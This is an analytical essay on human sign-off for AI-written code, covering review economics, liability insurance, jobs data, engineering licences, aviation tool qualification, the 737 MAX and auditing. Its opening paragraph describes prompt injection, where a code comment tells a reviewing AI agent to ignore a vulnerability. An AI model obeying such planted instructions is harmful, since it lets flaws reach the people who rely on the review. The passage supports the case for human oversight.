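Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has fully solved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to an AI in material it will read, and that human reviewers don't have this problem. For example, an attacker could submit code with a comment telling the reviewing agent to ignore a vulnerability. Adding agents may not help much, because the same comment could mislead all of them. A project that accepts code from strangers therefore has a reason to keep people in the review even when a change looks routine.

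In his replies about architecture and ethics, he keeps human judgement but moves it to other stages. He would settle architecture in design documents and separate reviews, and ethical questions when people write the requirements and monitor the product. He expects developers to become "specifiers" and "orchestrators". If he is right, sign-off would be a small part of the job, and most human work would come before the code exists.

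### What fifteen minutes of sign-off is worth

A company can compare the cost of a sign-off with the losses it prevents. Let *p* be the chance that a change still contains a defect after the machine checks, *c* the chance that the person catches it, and *L* the cost if it gets through. On average the sign-off saves

*p* × *c* × *L*

and it is worth having if this exceeds the cost of the person's time.

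Suppose a sign-off costs $25, for fifteen minutes of work at $100 an hour. (Median pay for US developers and testers was $64.44 an hour in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, and employers also pay for benefits and overheads.) Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that a defect remains and a 10% chance that the person catches it if it does. If a failure costs $5,000, the sign-off saves 0.02 × 0.10 × $5,000 = $10 on average, and the company loses $15 by requiring it. If a failure costs $500,000, the sign-off saves $1,000 on average and the company gains $975. The sign-off breaks even when a failure costs $12,500.

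A longer examination changes the picture. Suppose an hour's work, including tests against outside data, catches 30% of the residual defects and costs $100.

| Cost of a failure | Net gain from 15 minutes | Net gain from one hour | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | −$15 | −$70 | No human sign-off |
| $15,000 | $5 | −$10 | 15 minutes |
| $500,000 | $975 | $2,900 | One hour |

With these numbers, the fifteen-minute sign-off is the best choice only when a failure costs between $12,500 and $18,750. Below that range the company should rely on the machines, and above it the engineer should do a proper examination. The range would be wider if an hour-long examination caught only slightly more than the fifteen-minute sign-off. Still, a brief human approval on every change can be a poor compromise, because it takes too much time when a failure would be cheap and too little when it would be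 expensive.

This is a reason to base risk tiers on what a failure would cost and what a person could find, rather than on the number of lines. If the eleven-line tax fix could cost the shop $20,000 in refunds and staff time, the hour of review is justified, but the reviewer should know about tax rates. An engineer who knows nothing about them might have a 2% chance of catching the error in fifteen minutes, so their sign-off would pay for itself only if a failure cost more than $62,500.

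Tiers would also change the staffing. Suppose the company with 30,000 daily changes puts 2% of them in its top tier and spends an hour reviewing each. It also spends an hour on each of a random 1% of the rest, to find out how many defects the machines miss. The top tier takes 600 hours and the sample 294, for a total of 894. That is about a third of the time five-minute approvals for everything would take, and people actually examine the changes they sign. Without something like the sample, the company would be guessing at *p* and basing its tiers on that guess.

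As AI reviewers improve, a smaller share of changes will be worth a human sign-off. If *p* falls from 2% to 0.5%, the fifteen-minute sign-off breaks even only when a failure costs $50,000. The number of changes could still grow enough to keep the signers busy.

### Who loses when nobody checks

The calculation so far assumes that the company pays for every failure. Suppose instead that a failure costs $40,000, of which the company bears a quarter and its customers the rest. The fifteen-minute sign-off saves the company and its customers a combined $80 on average, well above its cost of $25. But the company's share of that saving is only $20, so a company that considers only its own costs will skip the sign-off.

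Catalini and colleagues expect this to happen widely. They also point out that one company's checking can help others by producing better tools and knowledge about how agents fail. Each company pays the full cost of its own checks but receives only part of the benefit, so in their model companies check too little whenever they bear less than the whole loss. Strict liability or compulsory insurance would raise the budget *B* by making the company pay for more of the damage.

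Whether companies buy too little verification depends on what else a model includes. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), company owners choose how much AI capacity and how much verification to buy, and they don't necessarily buy too little verification. More verification makes losses less likely, but this gain may or may not outweigh an effect on wages. However, in the same model, society is better off if a little money moves from AI capacity to verification, starting from what owners would choose for themselves. For a software company, that would mean running slightly fewer agents and checking more of what they do.

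The problem can also arise inside a company. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. The worker weighs the chance of catching an error against the effort, much as in the formula above, except that *L* is now the worker's own stake. An engineer whose employer would lose $500,000 might personally lose a good performance rating. If they value that rating at less than $12,500 and their time at $100 an hour, fifteen minutes of checking isn't worth it to them.

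Even an engineer who judges the risks perfectly, with no automation bias or laziness, can check less than the company wants. Huang and colleagues also find sharp thresholds. One worker may check the AI's work while another, with nearly the same ability to spot errors, accepts it unchecked. A better AI can even make some workers less valuable to their employer, because they stop checking when it makes fewer errors. These results come from a model, but they suggest that telling engineers to be careful will achieve little if their employer rewards them only for the number of changes they merge.

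### Selling the promise to pay

Catalini and colleagues predict that AI companies will sell liability underwriting, which means agreeing to cover someone else's possible losses for a fee. A customer would buy an agent's work together with a promise of compensation if the work goes wrong.

Suppose a supplier's agents make changes that fail 2% of the time, and the supplier pays $5,000 in compensation for each failure. It should expect to pay $100 per change, and its fee must cover this, its running costs and a reserve for bad years. If spending another $10 per change on checks would halve the failure rate, the supplier would save $50 in compensation per change. It therefore has a reason to pay for the checks, and a supplier that checks well can charge less than its competitors.

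This solves part of the problem of skipped checks, because the company that decides how much to check also pays for the errors it misses. It works only if the supplier can measure how often its agents fail and can afford to pay for the failures. Catalini and colleagues expect large, well-funded companies to dominate the business because they can afford to pay.

Shared errors make insurance harder. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. It should expect about ten claims, worth $1 million. If failures are unrelated, the number of claims will rarely be far from ten. But if all 1,000 customers use the same model and a faulty update breaks their software on the same day, the claims could reach $100 million. Insurers would have to limit how many customers depend on any one model, or charge much more.

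Catalini and colleagues give ElevenLabs, an AI voice company, as an early example. In February 2026 it launched an insured voice agent after getting a certification called AIUC-1 from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The certifier ran simulated attacks on the agent to estimate its risks, and insurers used the results to decide what they would cover.

Insurance for voice agents complicates the prediction that engineers will become underwriters, although a voice agent isn't a code reviewer. The insurers rely on test results for the whole system, so nobody has to sign for each conversation. They also provide the money to cover losses. An engineer who signs for a release usually can't pay for a $500,000 failure, so their signature is evidence about the software and a promise to answer for their own work, not insurance. If insurers get better evidence from failure rates than from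 signatures, underwriting could reduce the number of sign-offs.

### When the signature finds nothing

People may also still have to sign off after their reviews have stopped finding errors. A customer's contract may require a named approver, a regulator may want someone to question after an accident, or managers may want to know whom to blame. Bashi AI, for example, wanted named approvers partly to reassure prospective clients.

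If a customer pays only for the name, the company gains nothing from the fifteen minutes of examination. At $100 an hour, those fifteen minutes cost $25, while a thirty-second click costs 83 cents and satisfies the same contract. Human work would still have moved towards sign-off, in that many people would sign, but signing would take little of their time and skill.

Catalini and colleagues expect buyers to pay extra for work with labels such as "human-approved", because they consider such labels hard to fake. But a person can click "approve" without checking anything, so the label is hard to fake only if it comes with a record of what the person tested and found. Buyers who realize this might ask for that record, or they might ask the supplier to compensate them for failures and stop caring who approved the code.

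### When machines can do the checking too

The strongest objection to the idea that humans will mainly verify work is that verification is getting cheaper too. In an extension of their model, Catalini and colleagues let a company choose between a human check and an AI check whose cost falls as computing power grows. Eventually the AI check is cheaper for almost everything. They regard this as a trap, because AI reviewers share the blind spots of the agents they check, so more work seems verified while its real quality may fall.

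How serious the trap is depends on the size of the penalty for shared errors, which they assume to be large without measuring it. The evidence shows that AI reviewers share many errors but still catch a lot of bugs. Some machine checks, such as proof checkers, don't share a language model's blind spots. A company could therefore automate much of its checking without falling into the trap if it tests the checkers against known defects.

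People who verify AI work may also speed up their own replacement, which Catalini and colleagues call the "codifier's curse". When an expert corrects an agent, the correction becomes data that can train the next one to catch that kind of error without the expert. The Claude Code team does something similar when it turns past incidents into test cases for its AI reviewer.

Some human work would remain even if machines could check everything. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) divides the human effort in a project of size *E* into specifying what is new and verifying the result. If *ν* is the share of the project that is new and *c*<sub>v</sub> is the effort of verifying each unit of work, the total is roughly (*ν* + *c*<sub>v</sub>) × *E*. In a 1,000-hour project where *ν* is 10% and *c*<sub>v</sub> is 5%, people spend 100 hours on specification and 50 on verification. Perfect automatic checking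 would remove only the 50 hours, because people would still have to decide what counts as a correct result.

This framework describes a plausible end to the movement towards sign-off. Engineers would move from writing code to checking it, and then to deciding what the software should do as machines took over the checks. But the framework does not measure how much of a typical software project is new, and AI may also help people write specifications.

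### What happens to the jobs

Labour economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Catalini and colleagues summarise a model by Acemoglu and Restrepo in which automation replaces people in some tasks but also creates new ones that people do better than machines. Whether an occupation grows then depends on how quickly it loses old tasks and gains new ones, and on how much more of its product customers buy when the price falls.

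Suppose a software project takes 100 hours: 25 for design, 60 for writing code and 15 for checking. If agents take over all the writing, 40 hours of human work remain. The lower price might lead customers to order two and a half times as many projects, which would bring total human hours back to 100. People would then spend 62.5% of their time on design and 37.5% on checking. If agents also cut checking to 5 hours per project, design would take up five sixths of the remaining work. More demand can therefore preserve the jobs without making them mainly about sign-off.

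Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, are cautiously optimistic about demand. They have their own sandwich model, in which people decide what to build, agents help build it, and people deliver it. They expect AI to shrink the middle layer and the other two to resist automation. Delivery is broader than underwriting, so an engineer could spend a lot of time on it without signing for anything.

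Narayanan and Kapoor also examine layoffs that companies or the press attributed to AI, and in each case find another explanation. For example, Snap cut about 1,000 jobs in April 2026 after an activist investor demanded savings, and many of the cuts fell on its augmented reality division instead of on programmers generally. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether AI was a reason. By late May 2026 only one had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers, but companies can have reasons not to say yes. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI is more likely to reduce hiring than to cause layoffs, so a low number of layoffs is only weak evidence that demand for engineers is healthy.

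The hiring figures are less reassuring. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that open engineering roles at tech companies grew by 29% through 2024 and 15% through 2025, but by only 2.5% in the year to November 2026. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. Higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic may explain much of the fall, since it began before coding agents were widely useful. Demand is also uneven. *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports a 15% rise in US software job listings, led by senior and AI-related roles, and a 20% fall in young developers' employment.

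Total employment has held up better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,717,800 software developers and 187,600 quality assurance analysts and testers in the United States in 2025. It projects that developer employment will grow by 10% and tester employment by 6% by 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics now projects 10% growth for the two groups together, down from 15% a year earlier. Neither figure is a good guide to what AI will do. The agency's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that it assumes technology and productivity will progress much as they have in the past, makes only conservative adjustments for AI, and doesn't intend its projections as forecasts.

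Comparing developers with testers is more informative. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, which uses the agency's earlier data, lists 201,700 testers in 2024, so their number fell by 7% in a year, while the number of developers rose by about 1.4%. If human work were simply moving from writing software to checking it, the number of testers should have risen. One year's change may reflect revised data or new job titles, and developers may have taken over some of the testers' work. But the fall fits the view that machines are taking over checking as well as coding.

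Job openings are a small sign that human work is also moving towards deciding what to build. Rachitsky finds that openings for product managers, who decide what a product should do, have grown by 56% since the start of 2023, compared with 43% for engineers. But hiring of product managers has not grown, though it has held up better than hiring of engineers.

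## What do engineering licences and aircraft certification show?

Civil engineers and aircraft makers were signing for other people's work long before coding agents existed. In the United States, the rules for buildings and roads rely mainly on a licensed engineer, who seals the plans and can lose the licence for sealing them improperly. Aviation rules rely more on evidence about the product and about any tool that replaces a human check. The aviation regulator also lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve designs on the government's behalf, an arrangement that failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX.

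### What an engineer's seal certifies

Engineering licences in the United States began in Wyoming, in response to bad maps. Anyone who wanted to use the state's water had to file an application with a map of the streams, canals and reservoirs involved. Clarence Johnston, who became state engineer in 1903, found that lawyers, notaries and other untrained people were drawing these maps (McGuirt, 2007, *The Professional Engineering Century*). He and some colleagues wrote a law, passed in 1907, that required anyone who offered their services to the public as an engineer or land surveyor to register with the state. Johnston later reported "a most astonishing change" in the maps within a few months.

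Disasters prompted some later laws. California created its licensing board in 1929, a year after the St. Francis Dam collapsed and killed hundreds of people. Texas created one in 1937, after a gas explosion at a school in New London killed nearly 300 students and teachers. But about 40 states had licensing laws by then, according to ASCE Texas Section's *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States*. The explosion therefore explains the timing of the Texas law better than the country's wider adoption of engineering licences.

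To get an engineering licence today, a candidate typically needs an accredited degree and four years of experience, and must pass one exam on the fundamentals of engineering and another on a specialty. Licensed engineers can seal plans, and state agencies require sealed plans for projects such as roads and many buildings. One seal can cover the work of a large team. Wyoming's current law, *Practice of Professional Engineering and Professional Land Surveying*, exempts a licensed engineer's staff from needing their own licences if the engineer has responsible charge of the final designs.

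Responsible charge means directly controlling the work. North Carolina's rule, which NCDOT's *Ethics Program 2026* (2026) sets out, requires the engineer to have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it. The engineer must be able to change or reject the work while it is in progress as well as at the end, and to answer questions about the decisions behind it. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers, defines the term to exclude anyone who reviews drawings after others have prepared them, without taking part in the design.

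An engineer who seals plans without having directed the work therefore breaks the rule even if the plans are sound. The official who receives the plans usually can't redo the design and relies on the seal. If engineers could sell seals after a glance at the drawings, Wyoming's notaries could have kept making maps and paid an engineer to seal them. In Texas, the board can reprimand or fine an engineer who breaks its rules, or suspend or revoke their licence.

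### Could an engineer seal code that AI has checked?

State boards have begun to apply these rules to AI, though with bridges and groundwater in mind rather than software engineering. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI like any other software tool. Engineers may use it if they review the output and are already competent in the field, and they remain responsible for whatever they seal.

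North Carolina's licensing board is stricter in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). The engineer must exercise direct control, oversee all the data that goes into the AI, and be able to reproduce the output without it. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which brings the state boards together and runs the exams, adopted a position in 2025 requiring independent checks of AI output before anyone uses it. Idaho's board circulated the text in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), but noted that the state had not adopted it into law or rule.

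NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an ethics opinion that isn't law either, describes a hypothetical environmental engineer who uses an unfamiliar AI tool to draft a report on a contaminant and to design changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checks the report's key facts against journal articles but only skims the plans, and the client then finds misaligned dimensions and missing safety features in them. NSPE's ethics board faulted the engineer for uploading the client's data without permission and for leaving out citations, but concluded that the report had stayed under the engineer's direction and control. It concluded that the engineer had not kept responsible charge of the plans.

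The first conclusion is hard to reconcile with NSPE's definition, since the AI wrote the draft and the engineer reviewed it afterwards. Perhaps it mattered that the engineer had observed the site for over a year, chosen what information to give the AI and refined the prompts. If so, responsible charge depends as much on what the engineer does before the AI writes the draft as on how carefully they review it.

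The same reasoning applies to whoever signs for the online shop's tax fix. One engineer writes the rule that the shop must round once, on the total, directs the agent, works out several baskets by hand, and can explain why the result is right. That engineer could probably meet even North Carolina's test, because the fix's eleven lines are easy to reproduce. Code review as most software companies practise it doesn't meet NSPE's definition of responsible charge, so a colleague who first sees the change as a finished pull request might fall short even after reading every line carefully.

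If software adopted the standard, nobody's job could consist only of signing off. The signer would have to help specify and direct the work, which nobody could do for thousands of changes a day.

North Carolina's requirement that engineers be able to reproduce the output would also be hard to apply to AI review. An engineer can confirm a reported bug by looking at it, but would have to redo the whole review to reproduce a report of "no defects found". The guideline requires only that the engineer be able to do this, so an engineer could rely on the AI for most changes and still comply. A board would then have to judge whether someone who rarely reviews code unaided could still do it.

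Software is less like sealed plans after the signature. Drawings stay the same unless someone issues a revision, while a team may change its shared code hundreds of times between releases. A software engineer could seal each release instead of each change, but most software has no equivalent of the building department, which refuses plans without a seal.

### Why licences never took hold in software

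In June 1998 Texas became the first state to recognise software engineering as a discipline for licensing, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (1999). Communications of the ACM's *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* recalls that supporters expected licensing to improve education and software, though its authors had doubted this from the start.

The Texas board asked the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society to help define an exam. The two societies had been working together since 1993 to develop software engineering as a profession, with projects on a body of knowledge, a curriculum and a code of ethics. ACM's council voted against licensing in May 1999, and ACM stopped working on the Texas exam. In June 2000 ACM also left the societies' joint committee because the council felt that licensing was becoming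 the committee's main business, as ACM explained in Communications of the ACM.

*Not Now, Not Like This*, published in Communications of the ACM, set out the council's argument. Representatives of the Texas board had said they wanted to license software engineers to assure public safety. ACM's advisers concluded that no test could do this, because nobody knew how to certify that a program was sound. There were no "building codes for programs", and a licence might mislead people into thinking that there were.

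This is a demanding standard, because no exam guarantees that a civil engineer's bridge will stand. Licensing keeps out people who lack basic knowledge and lets a board stop those who ignore it. Supporters of licensing software engineers made a similar case, arguing that customers can't judge a developer's competence, that faulty software can kill people, and that many failures come from neglecting principles that experts already accept. A few of ACM's advisers also hoped that licensing would help the field mature, or thought that states would license software engineers anyway and that ACM should help them do it well.

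The more damaging objection was that licensing would not cover most of the people who write safety-critical software. According to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, state law has exempted employees of private industry since 1965, after companies complained that the licence requirement was unnecessarily restrictive. Nearly every state has a similar exemption. Knight and Leveson, who chaired an ACM task force on the question, pointed out in Communications of the ACM's *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* that consultants would need a licence but the employees who write the code for a medical device would not.

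They also listed practical problems:

- The exam on fundamentals covered chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which most programmers never study.
- Updating an exam took about three years, during which much of its software content would go out of date.
- Legal challenges had pushed the examiners towards multiple-choice questions, which seemed a poor way to test skill with safety-critical systems.
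- Courts had refused to hear malpractice claims against software engineers because they were not a licensed profession. A licence would expose them to such claims, and premiums in some professions reached $50,000 a year.

Someone harmed by careless work might welcome the chance to sue the person who signed for it. But Knight and Leveson worried that courts and insurers would then decide what counts as good engineering.

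NSPE, two IEEE bodies and the Texas board formed a group that began promoting a national software engineering exam in 2007, according to NSPE (2018). Ten state boards wrote in support, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*, and candidates first took the exam in 2013. Over five sittings, 81 people took it. Only 19 registered for April 2018, and NCEES ended the exam after April 2019. By comparison, NCEES's *2025 Squared* (2026) reports that 29,838 people took professional engineering exams in 2024–25.

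IEEE-USA InSight partly blames the fundamentals exam, which candidates had to pass first and for which many good software engineers were unprepared. It adds that those who were prepared could take the computer engineering exam instead. The industry exemption probably mattered more, because a programmer employed by a software company gained almost nothing from a seal, whereas civil engineers put up with years of preparation because some of their work requires one.

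AI weakens one old objection to licensing software engineers. Knight and Leveson asked which of the many people on a project, from requirements writers to testers, would need a licence. If agents do most of the writing and testing and a few people approve releases, it is easier to say who should hold the licence. NSPE (2023) argues that people who design, develop or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety should meet the standards of engineering licensure.

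However, the exemption remains, and a state would have to remove it for safety-critical software before a licence could do much. In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), the council's president, Elizabeth Beckett, acknowledges that fields such as cybersecurity don't always fit the current system and suggests assessing portfolios of work as well as exam results. She adds that this "does not mean licensing everything". New credentials for AI assurance avoid the problem by being voluntary, but that also lets employers ignore them.

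### When a tool may replace a human check

Knight and Leveson suggested that inspecting and certifying products might protect the public better than licensing people. Aviation already does this for software. Its main guidance is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 with DO-330, a companion document on tools. Regulators in the United States and Europe accept both.

A manufacturer first works out what a software failure could do. If a failure could cause a crash, the software is Level A. Levels B, C and D cover hazardous, major and minor failures, and Level E covers software whose failure has no effect on safety. The manufacturer must meet 71 objectives for Level A software and 26 for Level D. For some objectives, someone other than the developer must do the checking.

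Tool qualification is formal evidence that a tool can be trusted enough to replace a human check. The manufacturer needs it only if a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody does the verification that DO-178C requires for the tool's output. A coding agent could therefore write flight software without being qualified, as long as people or qualified tools then did every required review and test.

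When a tool does need qualification, the rigour required depends on the possible effects of a software failure and how the tool could contribute to one. Tool qualification levels range from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5, the least.

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces output that becomes part of the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
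| Checks the software, and its result also justifies cutting some other step | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks the software and could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Checking tools get off lightly because they can miss a fault but can't add one, and other checks may still catch what they miss.

#### A conventional example

Suppose a cockpit warning should sound when the aircraft is low and either the landing gear is up or the gear sensor has failed. For Level A software, the tests must show that each of these three conditions can change the outcome by itself. Testing four of the eight possible combinations is enough to show this.

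| Test | Aircraft low | Gear up | Sensor failed | Warning sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in altitude, 1 and 3 only in gear position, and 3 and 4 only in sensor state. A real program may contain thousands of such decisions, so engineers use a coverage tool to record which conditions the tests have exercised. If the tool wrongly reports that the tests have covered every condition, a fault in an untested one could reach an aircraft. The tool belongs in the bottom row of the table and needs TQL-5.

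To qualify the tool, the engineers write down what it must do, for which programming language and in which environment. They run it on small programs whose coverage they already know. If they leave out test 4, for example, the tool must report that no test has shown the effect of the failed sensor. They record the version and the results, and the approval covers that use of the tool on that project. When the supplier releases an update, the engineers work out what has changed and repeat any tests the change could affect. At TQL-5 they don't need evidence about how the supplier built the tool.

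#### What an AI reviewer would have to show

An AI reviewer that replaced only a person's reading of the code would apparently also need just TQL-5. Our inability to fully explain how language models work would therefore not rule it out. If the manufacturer also used the reviewer's reports to justify cutting some tests, it would move up a row. If the reviewer repaired the bugs it found and nobody verified the repairs, it would be producing flight software and would need TQL-1 for a Level A system.

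The engineers run into difficulty when they write down what the reviewer must do. They can't test "finds bugs" because it has no clear pass mark. They could test "reports every calculation that might divide by zero", but conventional analysis tools already do that. The useful requirement is to report every place where the code departs from what it should do, as human reviewers try to do. The best AI reviewer in CRBugBench would fail that requirement because it caught only 71.9% of the known bugs in open-source code.

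A regulator might accept a statistical requirement instead, although DO-330 doesn't set one. Suppose the reviewer must catch at least a share *r* of some kind of defect. A reviewer that catches exactly that share, and whose misses are independent, has a chance of

*r*<sup>*n*</sup>

of catching *n* planted defects in a row. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90%, the engineers need enough defects to bring 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> below 0.05, which is 29 without a single miss. For 99% they need 299, and for 99.9% they need 2,995. A reviewer that catches 72% would pass even the shortest of these tests less than once in 10,000 attempts.

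Opus 5 cost $2.97 per review in CRBugBench, so 299 reviews would cost about $888. Making 299 realistic defects of each kind and keeping them out of the model's training data would cost more. The engineers would also have to run each case several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the guidance, allowed only deterministic tools to qualify, meaning tools that always give the same output for the same input in the same environment.

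Each model update would then raise the question again. With a coverage tool, the supplier can often say which functions an update changed, so the engineers can repeat only the relevant tests. Retraining a language model may alter its behaviour anywhere, so the engineers would probably have to repeat every test. They would also need the supplier to keep the old version available and not change it without notice.

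Freezing the version can leave a company with a much worse reviewer than the latest one, which is rarely a problem with a coverage tool. A company that spent the five months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 requalifying the older model would have kept a reviewer that missed 523 of the 1,000 open-source bugs in CRBugBench, while the newer one missed 281. For software that changes slowly and can kill people, a reviewer with known weaknesses may still be preferable to a better one that nobody has tested. The online shop would do better to update quickly and rerun a smaller set of tests each time.

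The shop could still copy the general method. It could list the kinds of defect it relies on the AI reviewer to find, plant examples, record how many the reviewer misses, and repeat the test after every update. The Claude Code team does something similar when it tests its reviewer against past incidents. But the team decides for itself what score is good enough, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator.

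Aviation's rules on independence are harder to apply to AI. DO-178C allows a tool to replace the second person who would otherwise check a developer's work. That made sense for conventional tools, which don't repeat a programmer's misreading of a requirement. An AI reviewer based on the same model as the coding agent might meet the standard's wording but miss the same errors as the agent.

### Boeing's employees and the government's signature

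A manufacturer can meet every software objective and still build a dangerous aircraft if the requirements are wrong. The 737 MAX had a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

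The software did what Boeing had specified. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and react within about four seconds, and had rated the hazard in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic. A hazard rating that is too low, like a risk tier that is too low for a code change, leads to weaker checks at every later stage, and a qualified tool would not detect the error.

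Many of the approvals came from Boeing's own staff. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few specialists to check every part of every aircraft, so US law lets it delegate some of the work. From 2009 Boeing was authorised to choose employees who would decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether its designs met the rules. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans early in the MAX project and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

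The House transportation committee's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees in this role, 39% reported feeling undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it.

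In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, also reported signs of undue pressure. It found that the documents Boeing submitted never presented MCAS as one complete function that the FAA could evaluate. During development, Boeing had also raised the most that MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and some FAA officials who knew about the earlier version did not know about the change.

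A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and should be improved rather than abandoned. The manufacturer's engineers often know the design best, and a regulator that tried to check everything would have to employ many more engineers. The inquiries also criticised decisions the FAA made itself. The case against Boeing's arrangement is therefore narrower than a case against all delegation. The people who signed for the government depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion, and the government too often lacked the information to notice when they stayed silent.

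Congress tried to fix both problems in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a maker of large airliners selects to act on the FAA's behalf. These employees can speak to the FAA directly, and a manager who interferes with their work can face a civil penalty. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings that depend on those assumptions.

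The law has not removed the pressure entirely. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. Auditors face a similar conflict because the companies they examine pay them.

An engineer who approves releases at a software company depends on an employer in the same way, but has fewer protections. No regulator has approved their appointment, and usually no law specifically punishes a manager who pressures them. A company could copy part of the reform by ensuring that whoever is responsible for the release date doesn't set the approver's pay or performance rating, and by giving the approver someone outside the team to raise concerns with. The comparison fails where there is no external rule. Boeing's employees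 had to decide whether a design met published safety standards, while an engineer who approves the tax fix often has only the company's own idea of what is good enough.

If an AI reviewer replaced the human approver, fear of losing pay or promotion would no longer affect the review, but a manager could still influence it. The manager may be able to rewrite the reviewer's instructions, raise the threshold for reporting a defect, or move a change into a lower risk tier. The closest equivalent to the ban on interference is a rule like the Claude Code team's, which requires a person to approve changes to certain files that configure the checks. That rule protects the checks only if the person doesn't answer to the manager who wants them loosened.

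## What do financial audits and medical laboratories show?

An audit partner signs an opinion on accounts that summarise millions of transactions, although the audit team has looked at only a small fraction of them. Many hospital laboratories send out most of their blood results without anyone reading them first, under rules that the laboratory's director approved. Both occupations have had decades to work out what a person can honestly sign for without having checked everything, and who should check the signers.

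### How an auditor reaches an opinion

Auditors look for material errors in a company's accounts, not every error. Errors are material if they are big enough to change what an investor or lender would reasonably decide. A common rule of thumb for the threshold is 5% of profit before tax. If the online shop made a pre-tax profit of $8 million, its auditor might treat errors totalling $400,000 as material, and use a smaller threshold of $300,000 for the shop's inventory to leave room for errors elsewhere.

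The team works out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong, then tests the company's controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors. At the shop, one control might be that someone other than the buyer confirms each delivery. The team picks some deliveries and looks for evidence that they were confirmed this way. It also tests the amounts in the accounts, usually by checking a sample.

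Suppose the shop's books show $6 million of stock, spread over thousands of products. The auditor picks a random dollar in the first $100,000 and every 100,000th dollar after it, then selects the product each dollar belongs to. That makes 60 selections. A product with $100,000 of stock is certain to be selected, while one with $500 has a 1 in 200 chance. Someone then counts the selected products in the warehouse.

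If $300,000 of the stock didn't exist, 5% of the recorded dollars would be false. The chance that 60 random dollars would all be genuine is

0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 4.6%

so if the auditor finds no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the stock is overstated by less than $300,000. But suppose one selected product has $1,000 of stock in the books and only $600 on the shelves. That selection represents $100,000 of stock, and 40% of it was false, so the best estimate of the total error is $40,000. The upper limit, using two factors from a standard audit table, becomes

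$100,000 × (3 + 0.4 × 1.75) = $370,000

which is too high. Because of a $400 error, the auditor has to test more stock or ask the shop to investigate.

Auditors can test a smaller sample when controls are good. They often treat the risk of approving materially wrong accounts as the product of three chances: that a material error arises, that the controls miss it, and that the auditor's tests miss it too. If the auditor assumes that an error has arisen and that the controls have an even chance of stopping it, the tests can miss 10% of such errors and the overall risk will still be 5%, which takes 45 selections instead of 60. Like the earlier arithmetic for two code reviewers, this assumes that the checks fail independently. A dishonest warehouse manager could defeat both checks by falsifying the delivery records and preparing the shelves for the count, so auditing standards require auditors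 to consider whether managers have overridden the controls.

The partner in charge directs and reviews this work. In Britain the partner signs the opinion in their own name, while in the United States the firm signs and a public filing names the partner. For listed companies, a reviewer from outside the team also goes over the main judgements before anyone signs. The opinion gives "reasonable assurance", which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. It means that the partner judged the examination adequate, though it may not have covered everything.

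A software company could sample its merged changes in a similar way, with the most potentially harmful ones most likely to be selected. It would be harder to reach the same 95% confidence, because the shop's stock of a product can't be overstated by more than the amount in the books, while an eleven-line change can do far more harm than anyone expected. The company would have to estimate how much harm each change could do, and its confidence would be no more reliable than those estimates.

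### How auditing became a profession

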